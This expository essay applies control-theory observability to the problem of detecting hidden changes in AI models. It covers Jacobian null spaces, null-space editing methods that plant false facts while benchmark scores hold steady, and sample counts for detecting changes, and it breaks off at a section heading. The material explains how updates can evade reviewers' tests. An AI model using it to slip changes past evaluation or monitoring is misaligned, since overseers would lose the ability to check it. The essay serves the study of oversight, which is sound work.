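# Observability from control theory and the detection of hidden changes in AI dispositions

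## Observability in linear systems and the question of hidden changes in AI

Control theory is the mathematics of steering machines and processes by measuring what they do. Engineers can seldom measure everything. For example, the operator of a chemical reactor may need the temperature at the core but be able to measure it only at the wall. Control theorists call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs.

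People who review AI models have a related problem when a company updates a language model or lets it keep learning in use. If they compare its answers to a few thousand prompts before and after and see no difference, they have to decide what they can conclude from that.

Suppose the model handles complaints for a shop, and the update has left it willing to refund anyone who writes in Portuguese. If every test prompt was in English, the reviewers could not have noticed. A *disposition* is what a model would do on a class of inputs, whether or not those inputs ever occur, so this model's dispositions changed when it was updated, before any customer wrote to it in Portuguese. A *hidden change* is a change in dispositions that does not alter the model's answers to the sampled inputs, which are the inputs on which the reviewers see its behaviour.

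Let $f_w(u)$ be the answer that a model with weights $w$, the numbers that training adjusts, gives to input $u$. The reviewers know that $f_{w'}(u_i) = f_w(u_i)$ for the sampled inputs $u_1, \dots, u_m$. They want to infer the same for every input in some larger class, but the equations alone don't justify that. How wrong they could be depends on which changes leave the sampled answers the same. Control theory has a complete answer to the corresponding question for linear systems. Language models are far from linear, but a reader can check every step of the linear case by hand and later see exactly which step fails for language models.

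### State, output and Kalman's definition

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined the state of a system as the smallest collection of numbers that one must specify at a given moment to predict its behaviour from then on. For a falling stone, height and speed will do. How the stone came to have them makes no difference. For a trained network that answers one prompt at a time, the weights play this part, since together with the prompt they fix what the network does. (A model in mid-conversation also has a running state, built up from the text so far. Wherever a network comes up below, the state is its weights.)

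A linear system in discrete time has the form

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k).$$

The vector $x(k)$ holds the $n$ state variables at step $k$, $u(k)$ is the input, and $y(k)$ is the output, which the observer measures. The matrix $A$ turns each state into the next, $B$ determines how the input affects the state, and $C$ describes the sensors, with one row for each quantity they measure. The observer knows all three matrices and the input. Only the starting state $x(0)$ is unknown.

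Kalman called a weighted sum of the state variables observable if measuring the output over a finite time determines the sum's exact value, whatever the state is. A system is completely observable if every such sum is observable. Textbooks now tend to define unobservable states instead. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese call a starting state unobservable if, for every input, it produces the same output as the zero state. Gilbert (1963) described a system with such a state as having modes of behaviour that nobody can ascertain from the available outputs.

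### The rank test and the unobservable subspace

Leave the input at zero for the moment. The measurements are then $y(0) = Cx(0)$, $y(1) = CAx(0)$, $y(2) = CA^2x(0)$ and so on. Stacking the first $n$ of them gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} y(0)\\ y(1)\\ \vdots\\ y(n-1)\end{bmatrix} = \mathcal{O}\,x(0), \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C\\ CA\\ \vdots\\ CA^{n-1}\end{bmatrix}.$$

Two starting states that differ by a vector $\delta$ produce the same measurements exactly when $\mathcal{O}\delta = 0$, where $\mathcal{O}$ is the observability matrix. These vectors form the kernel of $\mathcal{O}$, called the *unobservable subspace*. The state can change along any direction in this subspace without affecting the output. If $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, the kernel contains only zero and the system is observable. If the rank is $r < n$, then $n - r$ independent directions are hidden.

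Watching for longer than $n$ steps does not help. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, $A^n$ is a combination of the lower powers of $A$, so every further row of the stack adds no information. A hidden difference also stays hidden as the system runs, because if $\delta$ lies in the unobservable subspace, so does $A\delta$. Lall concludes in *Observability and state estimation* that no signal processing can recover the missing part of the state, since the same record of inputs and outputs fits both candidate states.

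### A system with two states

Take

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0\\ 0 & 1.1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first state shrinks by a tenth at each step, the second grows by a tenth, and the sensor reads only the first. Here $CA = [0.9 \;\; 0]$, so

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0.9 & 0\end{bmatrix},$$

which has rank 1. The unobservable subspace is the whole second axis. Start the system at $(1, 0)$ or at $(1, 5)$ and the sensor reads 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on in both cases.

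Now put 0.1 in the upper right corner of $A$, so that a little of the second state leaks into the first. The sensor is the same as before, but $CA$ becomes $[0.9 \;\; 0.1]$ and

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0.9 & 0.1\end{bmatrix}$$

has rank 2. Two readings suffice: $x_1(0) = y(0)$ and $x_2(0) = 10\,(y(1) - 0.9\,y(0))$. If the readings are 1 and 0.95, the second state started at 0.5. So a sensor that never touches a quantity can still reveal it, provided the quantity influences something that the sensor does touch.

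The hidden part of a system may be a combination of the variables that the engineer named, rather than any one of them. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a small electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor matched in a particular way. Its two state variables are the magnetic flux in the coil and the charge on the capacitor. The current at the terminals depends on the flux minus the charge, and the applied voltage drives only their sum. If the difference is zero, the circuit looks from outside like a plain resistor, however much energy the coil and capacitor hold. Measurements at the terminals cannot reveal the sum, although neither variable is hidden on its own, so finding the hidden part requires a change of coordinates. In Kalman's terms, a system is unobservable when some choice of coordinates splits the state into two groups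 and the second group affects neither the first group nor the output.

### How visible is a direction?

The rank test gives only a yes or a no, which is too crude because it doesn't measure how much the calculation amplifies errors. The formula for $x_2(0)$ above multiplies the second reading, and any error in it, by 10. If the leak were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the factor would be 1,000, but the rank would still be 2.

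The graded version of the test is the observability Gramian. Over $N$ measurements it is

$$W_N = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (A^k)^{\top} C^{\top} C A^k .$$

For any change $\delta$ in the starting state, the number $\delta^{\top} W_N\, \delta$ equals the sum of the squared differences that $\delta$ makes to the $N$ outputs. It is zero exactly when $\delta$ is invisible over those measurements, and small when $\delta$ barely shows. (For a stable system the sum settles to a limit as $N$ grows, and many textbooks reserve the name for that limit.)

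In the example with the leak of 0.1, two measurements give

$$W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1.81 & 0.09\\ 0.09 & 0.01\end{bmatrix}.$$

A unit change in the first state scores 1.81 and a unit change in the second scores 0.01. With a leak of 0.001, the second score would be one millionth. Lall shows that if each reading carries independent random noise of variance 1, the covariance matrix of the least-squares estimate's errors is the inverse of the Gramian. Inverting $W_2$ gives a variance of 1 for the first state and 181 for the second. A system can therefore pass the rank test and still give its observer almost no information about part of the state. Unlike in the noiseless rank test, more measurements help in this case, because the second state grows and leaks more at each step. After ten measurements, its score is about 3.2.

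### Why the choice of input does not matter

With the input switched back on, the output is

$$y(k) = CA^k x(0) + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} CA^{k-1-j} B\,u(j).$$

The observer knows $A$, $B$, $C$ and every $u(j)$, and can therefore compute the sum and subtract it from the output. This leaves $CA^k x(0)$, which is the output with no input. Similarly, if two candidate starting states receive the same input, the sum is identical for both and cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.

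In the two-state system without the leak, let $B = (1, 1)^{\top}$ and apply an input of 3 at the first step. The start $(1, 0)$ leads to $(3.9, 3)$ and the start $(1, 5)$ leads to $(3.9, 8.5)$. The input adds 3 to the hidden state in both cases, and the sensor reads 3.9 in both. No other input would distinguish the two starts either. This is why Kalman could write that observability depends only on the outputs, and why *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) can set the input to zero without loss of generality.

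In a linear system, no input reveals more about the hidden state than any other, so choosing inputs carefully has no benefit. People who test language models, by contrast, put great effort into choosing prompts, because some prompts bring out behaviour that others do not. Much of the difficulty in applying the theory to AI comes from this property of linear systems.

Even in a linear system, the timing of measurements affects what an observer can learn. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of a particle that swings back and forth while an observer samples its position. Suppose one full swing takes two seconds and the observer takes a photograph every second. A particle that starts at the centre will be at the centre in every photograph, whether it is moving fast, moving slowly or standing still, so the photographs carry no information about its velocity. Photographs every half second would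 reveal the velocity.

Inputs do matter when the reviewer is comparing two systems rather than two starting states of one known system. Kalman proved that if an experimenter starts a system at rest, applies sharp pulses and records the responses, the records determine only the part of the system that the inputs can reach and the outputs reveal. Two systems with identical responses could differ in every other part.

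He illustrated this with analog computers, which used electrical components to simulate equations. A machine with more components than the equations require contains surplus parts, which may be unstable and invisible in the output. Noise disturbs them and the disturbance grows. Nobody notices while the linear equations hold, but eventually the machine exceeds its linear range and stops working. Similarly, in the example without the leak, a disturbance of 0.01 in the second state grows to more than 1 in fifty steps without affecting the sensor's readings. Control theorists address this concern with a weaker property than observability, called detectability. It requires only that every hidden part of the state die out by itself.

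### Two neighbouring ideas

The discussion so far has been about recovering the initial state, but a reviewer more often cares about the current one. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, distinguishes observability, which uses present and future measurements, from *reconstructability*, the recovery of the current state from measurements already taken. A system can be reconstructable without being observable. Changing the lower right entry of the first example from 1.1 to 0 makes the second state vanish after one step. Its starting value can't be recovered, but its current value is known to be zero. Dahleh and colleagues, who call this property constructability, state that after $n$ steps the current state is recoverable exactly when $A^n$ sends every unobservable starting state to zero.

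An operator who restores a model from a trusted saved copy is in this position, knowing the present weights but having learned nothing about what the previous ones had become. If $A$ is invertible, no step erases information, so recovering the current state is exactly as hard as recovering the first. The simplest such case is a model whose weights nobody changes, where $A$ is the identity matrix.

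Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, to mean adding logs, metrics and traces (a trace records the path of one request through the system) to a running service so that staff can find out why something failed. In state-space terms, this adds rows to $C$. It may well make the system more observable in Kalman's sense too, but a large volume of data doesn't guarantee that. If a million log entries all record the same weighted sum of a constant state, the observability matrix has rank 1. A language model can therefore change in ways that its "observability" dashboard doesn't show.

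### Control theory as a frame for alignment

Several researchers have recently described neural networks in terms of control theory, but they define "state" differently. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, treat the layers of a network as steps in time, so the state is the pattern of activity in a layer and the weights are the control input, set by training. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) examines whether the running state of a language model is observable. Both definitions are valid, but the claim that "the model is observable" is meaningless unless it specifies which quantities are unknown and which are measured.

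The proposal closest to the reviewers' problem makes the weights the state. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. His complaint is that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. He proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware up to society, with measurements and means of control at each. He illustrates the idea with a toy model of two adjacent layers, training and behaviour:

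$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t .$$

The weights $w_t$ change through the training update $u_t$ and random noise $\xi_t$. The observer sees one number $y_t$, such as a toxicity score, which is a fixed linear combination of the weights plus measurement noise $v_t$. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy measurements, estimates the weights from the scores, and a controller acts on the estimates.

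Since $A$ is the identity, every row of the observability matrix is $c^{\top}$, so the rank is 1 however many weights there are. With $n$ weights, $n - 1$ directions are hidden. For example, with two weights, let $c = (1, 1)$ and suppose the model's behaviour on some untested class of inputs depends on the difference $w_1 - w_2$. An update that moves the weights from $(2, 3)$ to $(4, 1)$ is hidden because the score stays at 5, but it changes the untested behaviour from $-1$ to $3$.

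The filter does not rescue the situation. Perrier uses a constant filter gain, which requires a steady level of uncertainty $P$ about the weights. With $A$ equal to the identity, his equation for $P$ reduces to

$$\Sigma_\xi = \frac{P c\,c^{\top} P}{c^{\top} P c + \sigma_v^2},$$

where $\Sigma_\xi$ is the covariance of the training noise and $\sigma_v^2$ the variance of the measurement noise. The right-hand side has rank 1. If training noise shakes the weights in two or more independent directions, as one would expect it to, the equation has no solution, and uncertainty about the hidden directions grows with every update.

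Perrier offers the model as an illustration and says elsewhere that the states in the middle of the stack are only partially observable. He responds to the objection that real networks are too large and too nonlinear by saying that control theory has tools for handling uncertainty, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. That seems fair, but those tools still need measurements that bear on the quantity of interest, and the model takes its one measurement as given, with no check that it is the right one. Anyone who adopts this framework first has to decide which outputs to measure and how many.

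The standard way to make an unobservable system observable is to add outputs. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* describes a power plant whose operators set the rod levels and measure the power generated. The temperature of the rods is one of the system's states. If the operators cannot work out the temperature from the power, another sensor may help them do so. For an AI model, the extra outputs could be responses to more test prompts, the probabilities behind each answer, or readings from inside the network.

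When the weights are fixed, each independent linear reading removes one hidden direction, so $m$ readings of $n$ weights leave at least $n - m$ hidden directions. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) classifies this case as identifiability, the special case of observability in which the unknown quantities are constant. It attributes the limits of both to mappings that produce the same output from different internal values.

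However, reviewers don't need to know every weight. Kalman's definition applies to one weighted sum at a time, and a sum is observable whenever it is a combination of the rows of $\mathcal{O}$, even if most of the state is unobservable. In the toy model, a second reading that responds to $w_1 - w_2$ would expose the update from $(2, 3)$ to $(4, 1)$. The toy model understates the difficulty, though, because the row $c$ is given. In a real network, each prompt has its own row, which changes as the weights change.

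## Changes in a network's weights that leave the sampled answers unchanged

In a neural network, calculus supplies the row that belongs to each prompt. The state is again the weight vector $w$, which moves only when somebody trains or edits the model. The output is the set of answers to the sampled inputs, expressed as numbers such as the log-probability of a particular reply. If the weights move by a small vector $d$, the answer to input $u_i$ changes by about $J_i d$, where the Jacobian $J_i$ holds the derivative of that answer with respect to every weight. Stacking the sampled inputs gives

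$$\begin{bmatrix} f_{w+d}(u_1) - f_w(u_1)\\ \vdots\\ f_{w+d}(u_m) - f_w(u_m)\end{bmatrix} \approx J d, \qquad J = \begin{bmatrix} J_1\\ \vdots\\ J_m\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix $J$ corresponds to the observability matrix $\mathcal{O}$, but its rows come from different prompts given to a network with fixed weights rather than from measurements of one moving system at successive steps. A weight change $d$ with $Jd = 0$ leaves every sampled answer unchanged, at least to first order, so the null space of $J$ corresponds to the unobservable subspace. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, write out this stacked matrix and compute it with backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training.

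In this translation, unlike in the linear theory, the equation is only approximate and $J$ depends on the weights. A network small enough to work through by hand shows the consequences.

### A network with two units

Let

$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(x - b), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. The network starts with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ and $b = 3$, so $f(x) = x$ for every positive $x$. The reviewer samples $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ and gets the answers 1 and 2.

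The row for an input $x$ lists the derivatives with respect to $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. They are $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, $\mathrm{relu}(x-b)$, and either $-w_2$ (if $x > b$) or 0 (if $x < b$). For the two sampled inputs,

$$J = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 2 & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The rank is 1, and the null space contains every combination of moves in $w_2$ and $b$.

Changing $w_2$ to $-4$ leaves the answers at exactly 1 and 2, because both sampled inputs lie below 3, where the second unit is off. But $f(5)$ changes from 5 to $5 - 4 \times 2 = -3$. A third test at $x = 5$ would have added the row $[5 \;\; 2 \;\; 0]$ and exposed the change.

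Changing $b$, by contrast, does not affect the answer to any input while $w_2 = 0$, because the network multiplies the second unit's output by zero.

Once $w_2 = -4$, however, $b$ counts. Sliding it from 3 to 1.5 turns $f(2)$ from 2 into $2 - 4 \times 0.5 = 0$. The Jacobian at $b = 3$ gives no warning of this. The derivative of $f(2)$ with respect to $b$ is zero there and stays zero until $b$ passes 2, when the second unit switches on for the input 2. At the new weights,

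$$J = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5 & 4\end{bmatrix},$$

which has rank 2. The null space has shrunk from a plane to a line, in the direction $(0, 8, -1)$.

That line is only a tangent to the curve $w_2(2 - b) = -2$, on which the weights keep $f(2)$ at 0 when $w_1 = 1$. A step along the tangent from $w_2 = -4$, $b = 1.5$ to $w_2 = -2$, $b = 1.25$ moves $f(2)$ to 0.5, while a step a tenth as long moves it to only 0.005. Making a large change to the weights without changing the sampled answers therefore requires repeatedly recomputing the direction.

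In a linear system, the unobservable subspace is the same at every state. In this network it depends on the current weights, so a change with no effect on behaviour can affect which later changes a test will catch. Suppose the reviewer adds the test at $x = 5$ to those at 1 and 2, and the weights start again at $w_2 = 0$ and $b = 3$. Moving $b$ to 10 changes no answer anywhere. If $w_2$ then moves to $-4$, the three sampled answers stay the same because their inputs all lie below 10, but $f(12)$ drops from 12 to 4. If $b had stayed at 3, the test at 5 would have caught the change in $w_2$.

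### Counting rows and columns

As in the linear case, each row removes at most one hidden direction. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and the reviewers record one number for each of 5,000 prompts. To first order, at least 7,999,995,000 independent directions are then hidden. If the reviewers instead record the probabilities of all 100,000 tokens (word pieces) that could begin each reply, they get 500 million rows, which still leaves at least 7.5 billion hidden directions.

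They could also record such probabilities at many positions in every reply. The rows would eventually outnumber the weights, and counting alone could then no longer prove that some weight changes stay hidden. The rank would depend on how much the rows repeat one another, as in the two-unit network, where the row for $x = 2$ is twice the row for $x = 1$. Reviewers who read only the text of the replies detect less, because a small shift in probabilities often leaves the most likely words unchanged.

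The count is for infinitesimal changes to the weights, but it also holds for finite ones. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove this for fully connected ReLU networks. Around almost every setting of the weights, the nearby settings that give exactly the same answers to the sample form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the rank of $J$.

They also prove that the rank depends, almost everywhere, only on which units are on for which sampled inputs. Their smallest example has one hidden unit and four weights, $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{relu}(ax + c) + e$, sampled at 0, 1 and 2. If the unit is off for all three inputs, the answers depend only on $e$ and the rank is 1. The rank is 2 if the unit is on for one input and 3 if it is on for two. If it is on for all three, the rank is 2 again, because the three answers lie on a straight line and determine only its slope and height.

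### Redundant weights and changes that the sample misses

At the starting weights, the two-unit network had two hidden directions, $b$ and $w_2$. Because $b$ is redundant, moving it changes nothing on any input, so there is no change in disposition for a reviewer to detect. Moving $w_2$ changes what the network does for every input above 3, and this change is hidden only because the sample contains no such inputs.

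Let $r$ be the rank of $J$ on the sample and $r^*$ the highest rank that any set of inputs could give at the same weights. With $n$ weights, $n - r^*$ directions are redundant and another $r^* - r$ are hidden only because of the sample. In the example, $n = 3$, $r = 1$ and $r^* = 2$, so there is one direction of each kind.

In experiments with networks that classify handwritten digits, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found that $r^*$ stayed close to the number of weights, while the rank on the training and test images fell during training. Ordinary images therefore revealed fewer directions in the trained network than in the untrained one, and the directions they missed were mostly real changes of function rather than redundancy. Corrupted or highly random images could raise the rank to its maximum. This makes the missed directions a little less worrying, since a change that shows only on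 noise may never matter to anyone. The rank counts such a change the same as one that affects every customer who writes in Portuguese.

In theory, a larger random sample would close the gap, and the same paper bounds how large it must be. A relu network divides its inputs into regions and acts as a single linear function within each. Let $p$ be the chance that a random input lands in the least likely region, and $n^*$ the smallest number of inputs that can reach the rank $r^*$. A random sample of $N \ge 2n^*/p$ inputs then falls short of $r^*$ with probability at most $4/(Np)$. If $n^*$ is 1,000 and the least likely region turns up once in a million inputs, the guarantee requires 2 billion inputs, and the probability of falling short is at most 0.2%. Fewer might be enough in practice. But the theorem assumes that the sampling can reach every region, and a test set written entirely in English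 doesn't meet that condition for a model whose users write in many languages.

### When the function determines the weights

Every network has some redundancy. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Neither does doubling all the weights into a relu unit and halving the weights out of it, because $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{relu}(2z) = \mathrm{relu}(z)$. Flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit also leaves the output unchanged. Control theorists were among the first to study how much redundancy remains beyond these symmetries.

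Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a tanh network with one hidden layer is minimal, meaning that no such network with fewer units computes the same function, then the function determines the weights up to swaps of hidden units and sign flips. In *For neural networks, function determines form*, Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved a similar theorem for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Under mild conditions, two such networks with the same input–output behaviour must have the same number of units and, apart from relabelling and sign flips, the same weights.

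The two-unit network shows why minimality matters. When $w_2 = 0$, the second unit is superfluous, so $b$ can take any value without changing $f$. If $w_2 \neq 0$, the full graph of $f$ determines all three parameters: $w_1$ is the first slope, $b$ is where the line bends, and $w_2$ is the change in slope there.

Results for relu networks with many layers came later. Phuong and Lampert (2020) dealt with networks whose layers never widen, and Grigsby and colleagues (2023) with networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, cover every relu architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. They prove that each such architecture has an open set of weight settings that the function determines up to swaps and rescalings. Each hidden unit contributes one free rescaling, so the largest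 number of independent directions that any inputs can reveal is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. In a network with a million weights and 2,000 hidden units, only 0.2% of the directions are then redundant.

The "most" in their title refers to architectures. The theorem doesn't give the share of weight settings that have this property, or guarantee that training finds one. For example, in any hidden layer after the first, a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative never switches on, so every weight leading into it is redundant. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of networks that are minimal but have further continuous redundancy, so Sussmann's link between redundancy and superfluous units doesn't hold for deep ReLU networks. Researchers have only begun to classify the symmetries of transformers, the architecture behind language models.

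In these theorems, "the function" that determines the weights means the answers to all inputs. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) point out in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that the earlier uniqueness results for relu networks assume the function is known on the whole input space, or at least on an open region of it, which no finite test set provides. They give conditions that one can check for a finite sample. If the rank of $J$ equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, then, under mild conditions, no nearby weights give the same answers except by rescaling, though weights further away might. Reaching that rank also requires at least that many measured numbers, which for a large model means billions.

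The uniqueness theorems are bad news for the reviewer. A small sample leaves an enormous null space, and where the theorems apply, hardly any of that space is redundant, because nearly every direction in it changes the network's answer to some input.

### Editing a model inside the null space

Engineers use these directions to correct facts in a language model without retraining it or damaging its other abilities. Many methods for correcting facts alter one kind of weight matrix $W$, which turns an internal vector $k$, called the key, into an output vector. The key might encode "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the output "Paris". To edit the fact, engineers add a matrix $\Delta$ so that $W + \Delta$ turns the key into a different output.

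Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, first collect keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, as a stand-in for everything the model should retain, and put them in a matrix $K_0$. They then compute a projection $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$ and apply $\Delta P$ in place of $\Delta$, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 .$$

In a small example, $W = [2 \;\; 7]$ and the only key to preserve is $(1, 0)$. The projection $P$ sets the first coordinate to zero, so an edit $\Delta = [3 \;\; 5]$ becomes $[0 \;\; 5]$. This leaves the output for $(1, 0)$ at 2 and raises the output for $(0, 1)$ from 7 to 12. It also raises the output for $(1, 1)$ from 9 to 14, although that key was chosen for neither preservation nor editing.

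Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, each replacing a true fact with a false one. The model preferred the false answer in 7.85% of cases before the edits and 98.90% afterwards. For paraphrased questions, the figure rose from 10.58% to 94.22%. Scores on six general language tests held steady up to 3,000 edits, so a reviewer who relied on those tests would not have detected thousands of false beliefs in the model. The score for neighbouring facts, which the edits should have left unchanged, fell from 89.48% to 67.88%, much as the output for $(1, 1)$ changed in the miniature.

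Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main scores and then continued editing the model. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. By 10,000, the same Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses the right requests also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits concerned refusals. They suggest this may be because the method computes the null space only once, from a fixed sample, while the edits accumulate. The protection is thus tied to the original model. Similarly, in the two-unit network, a direction that was safe at one setting of the weights was unsafe at another.

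They also found that the edited models produced incoherent text even when the scores based on probabilities matched those in the original paper. They could not rule out a fault in the published code, so this is weak evidence about the method itself. It still bears on the choice of output, because it shows that probability scores can easily miss a breakdown that anyone reading the text would notice.

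Null-space methods also work for ordinary training. In *LoRA-Null*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) build on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes $W$ and adds a product of two thin matrices, $BA$. They choose $A$ so that $AX \approx 0$, where $X$ holds the model's internal activations on 256 questions from the NQ Open dataset, and then train only $B$. $BAX$ therefore stays near zero whatever $B$ becomes. After they trained Llama 2 on mathematics this way, it solved 44.95% of the school problems in the GSM8K test, against 42.99% with plain LoRA. Its score on TriviaQA, a quiz that supplied none of the 256 questions, fell only from 52.51 to 51.2, whereas plain LoRA reduced it to 45.95. On NQ Open, the source of the 256 questions, the score fell by nearly half, from 18.83 to 9.7, though plain LoRA reduced it to 1.16. The directions they used have the smallest effect on $X$, but that effect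 need not be zero, and the 256 questions are only a sample of the dataset.

Both methods protect what happens inside a layer. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) protect the final answers instead, which is closer to the reviewers' problem. They average $J^{\top} H J$ over a reference set, where $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the outputs change, and restrict the edit to directions in which the averaged matrix shows little curvature. Any weight change $d$ with $Jd = 0$ qualifies. They prove that, for a given layer, AlphaEdit's null space lies inside theirs. Theirs can be larger because an edit can change a layer's output without changing the final answer.

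They compared several methods by making 3,000 factual edits to the instruction-tuned Llama 3. The first column below gives the percentage of edited questions that the model then answered as intended. The other columns give its scores on exam questions (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), science questions (ARC-C) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | Edited facts | MMLU | IFEval | ARC-C | GSM8K |
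|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.1 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning, batch after batch | 3.6 | 68.8 | 19.4 | 40.5 | 6.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 55.0 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit changed most of the targeted answers without changing the MMLU score. Scores fell slightly on two of the other tests and rose in mathematics. AlphaEdit did much worse than in its original evaluation. Ikram and colleagues explain that its null space is so restrictive that one has to loosen the cut-off for the edits to work, which weakens the model's other abilities.

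The row for plain fine-tuning may be the most instructive, because nobody designed that method to hide anything. The MMLU score fell by only 0.7 points while the mathematics score fell from 73.5 to 6.5, so a reviewer who sampled only MMLU would have passed the model without noticing that it had lost most of its mathematical ability.

Ikram and colleagues, however, drew their reference set from Wikipedia rather than from the benchmarks, and found that as few as 100 samples were enough to keep the benchmark scores high. We could not have predicted this by counting rows. Different inputs evidently share many of the same sensitive directions, so preserving the answers to a few inputs also protects much of the behaviour that nobody sampled. The null space still has room for thousands of altered facts. But an update that disturbs broad abilities is less likely to escape a modest test than the worst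 case implies, although the fine-tuning result shows that it can.

In *Zero-Direction Probing*, Pandey (2025) proposes recording the null space of a model's activations before an update, meaning the directions in which the activations have no component, and treating any later signal in those directions as a sign of change. The proposal is purely theoretical so far. It would also miss any edit that leaves the activations on the monitored inputs exactly as they were, because there would still be no signal in those directions.

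AlphaEdit may not owe its success to the null space. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the projection at its default setting removes only a few dozen directions and lets nearly everything else through. Switching it off barely changed the scores. A separate penalty on the size of the edit protected the model, and performance collapsed without it. A stricter projection preserved more of the neighbouring facts but made the edits fail more often. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the projection removes much of the edit if the key of the fact to be changed resembles the keys to be preserved.

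Few directions in that layer are exactly null. Fang and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which measure how strongly the preserved keys use each direction, are rarely exactly zero, and they count anything up to 0.01 as zero. Most of the directions their edits use can therefore still slightly affect the layer's output on the preserved facts, and the edits go undetected on those facts because they are small.

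## Degrees of observability: how strongly a small change shows in the answers

Reviewers can in principle detect an effect that is small but not zero, provided they repeat the measurement often enough. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a reviewer who sees only text has to estimate those probabilities by asking the same question many times. The number of repeats depends on the size of the weight change and on its direction. (The state is again the weights, except where hidden activations come up below.)

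### From a weight change to a number of samples

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how hard it is to detect a small weight change from a very simple output, the first token of the reply to one prompt. The weight change is $\epsilon h$, where $h$ is a direction of length 1 and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. Let $p$ be the vector of probabilities for every token in the vocabulary except the last, whose probability follows from the others. The signal is the resulting shift in $p$, which to first order is $\epsilon J h$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of these probabilities.

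The noise comes from the sampling. If a sampled token is written as a vector with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, its covariance is $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, and the observed frequencies after $n$ samples have covariance $F/n$. The reviewer can combine the frequencies into a single score with coefficients $a$. The change shifts the score by $\epsilon\, a^{\top} J h$, and the variance of the score is $a^{\top} F a / n$. The choice $a = F^{-1} J h$ makes the squared shift as large as possible compared with the variance. The ratio is then $n \epsilon^2\, \mathrm{SNR}^2(h)$, with

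$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = h^{\top} J^{\top} F^{-1} J\, h .$$

In units of its own noise, the score of an unchanged model averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while that of a changed model averages $\epsilon \sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}(h)$. An alarm threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. To miss only 5% of changes, the changed model's average must lie another 1.645 above the threshold, so $\epsilon \sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}(h)$ must be 3.29. Squaring gives

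$$n \approx \frac{10.8}{\epsilon^2\, \mathrm{SNR}^2(h)} .$$

For error rates of 1% instead of 5%, the 10.8 becomes 21.6. Chauvin and colleagues prove that no test can do better in the limit of small changes and many samples. The formula gives a lower limit on the number of samples needed, because the best test requires knowing the original probabilities and the direction $h$. Reviewers have to estimate the probabilities and seldom know the direction.

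Suppose the shop's model begins its reply to a certain complaint with "Yes" with probability $p$ and with "No" otherwise. If the update shifts this probability by $\Delta p$, then $\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 = (\Delta p)^2 / (p(1-p))$. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 27,000 samples. Halving the rise quadruples the number of samples, to 108,000. A rise from 10% to 11% takes only about 9,700, since the frequency of a rarer answer fluctuates less. If $Jh = 0$, the change can't be detected with any number of samples.

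### Fisher information as a Gramian

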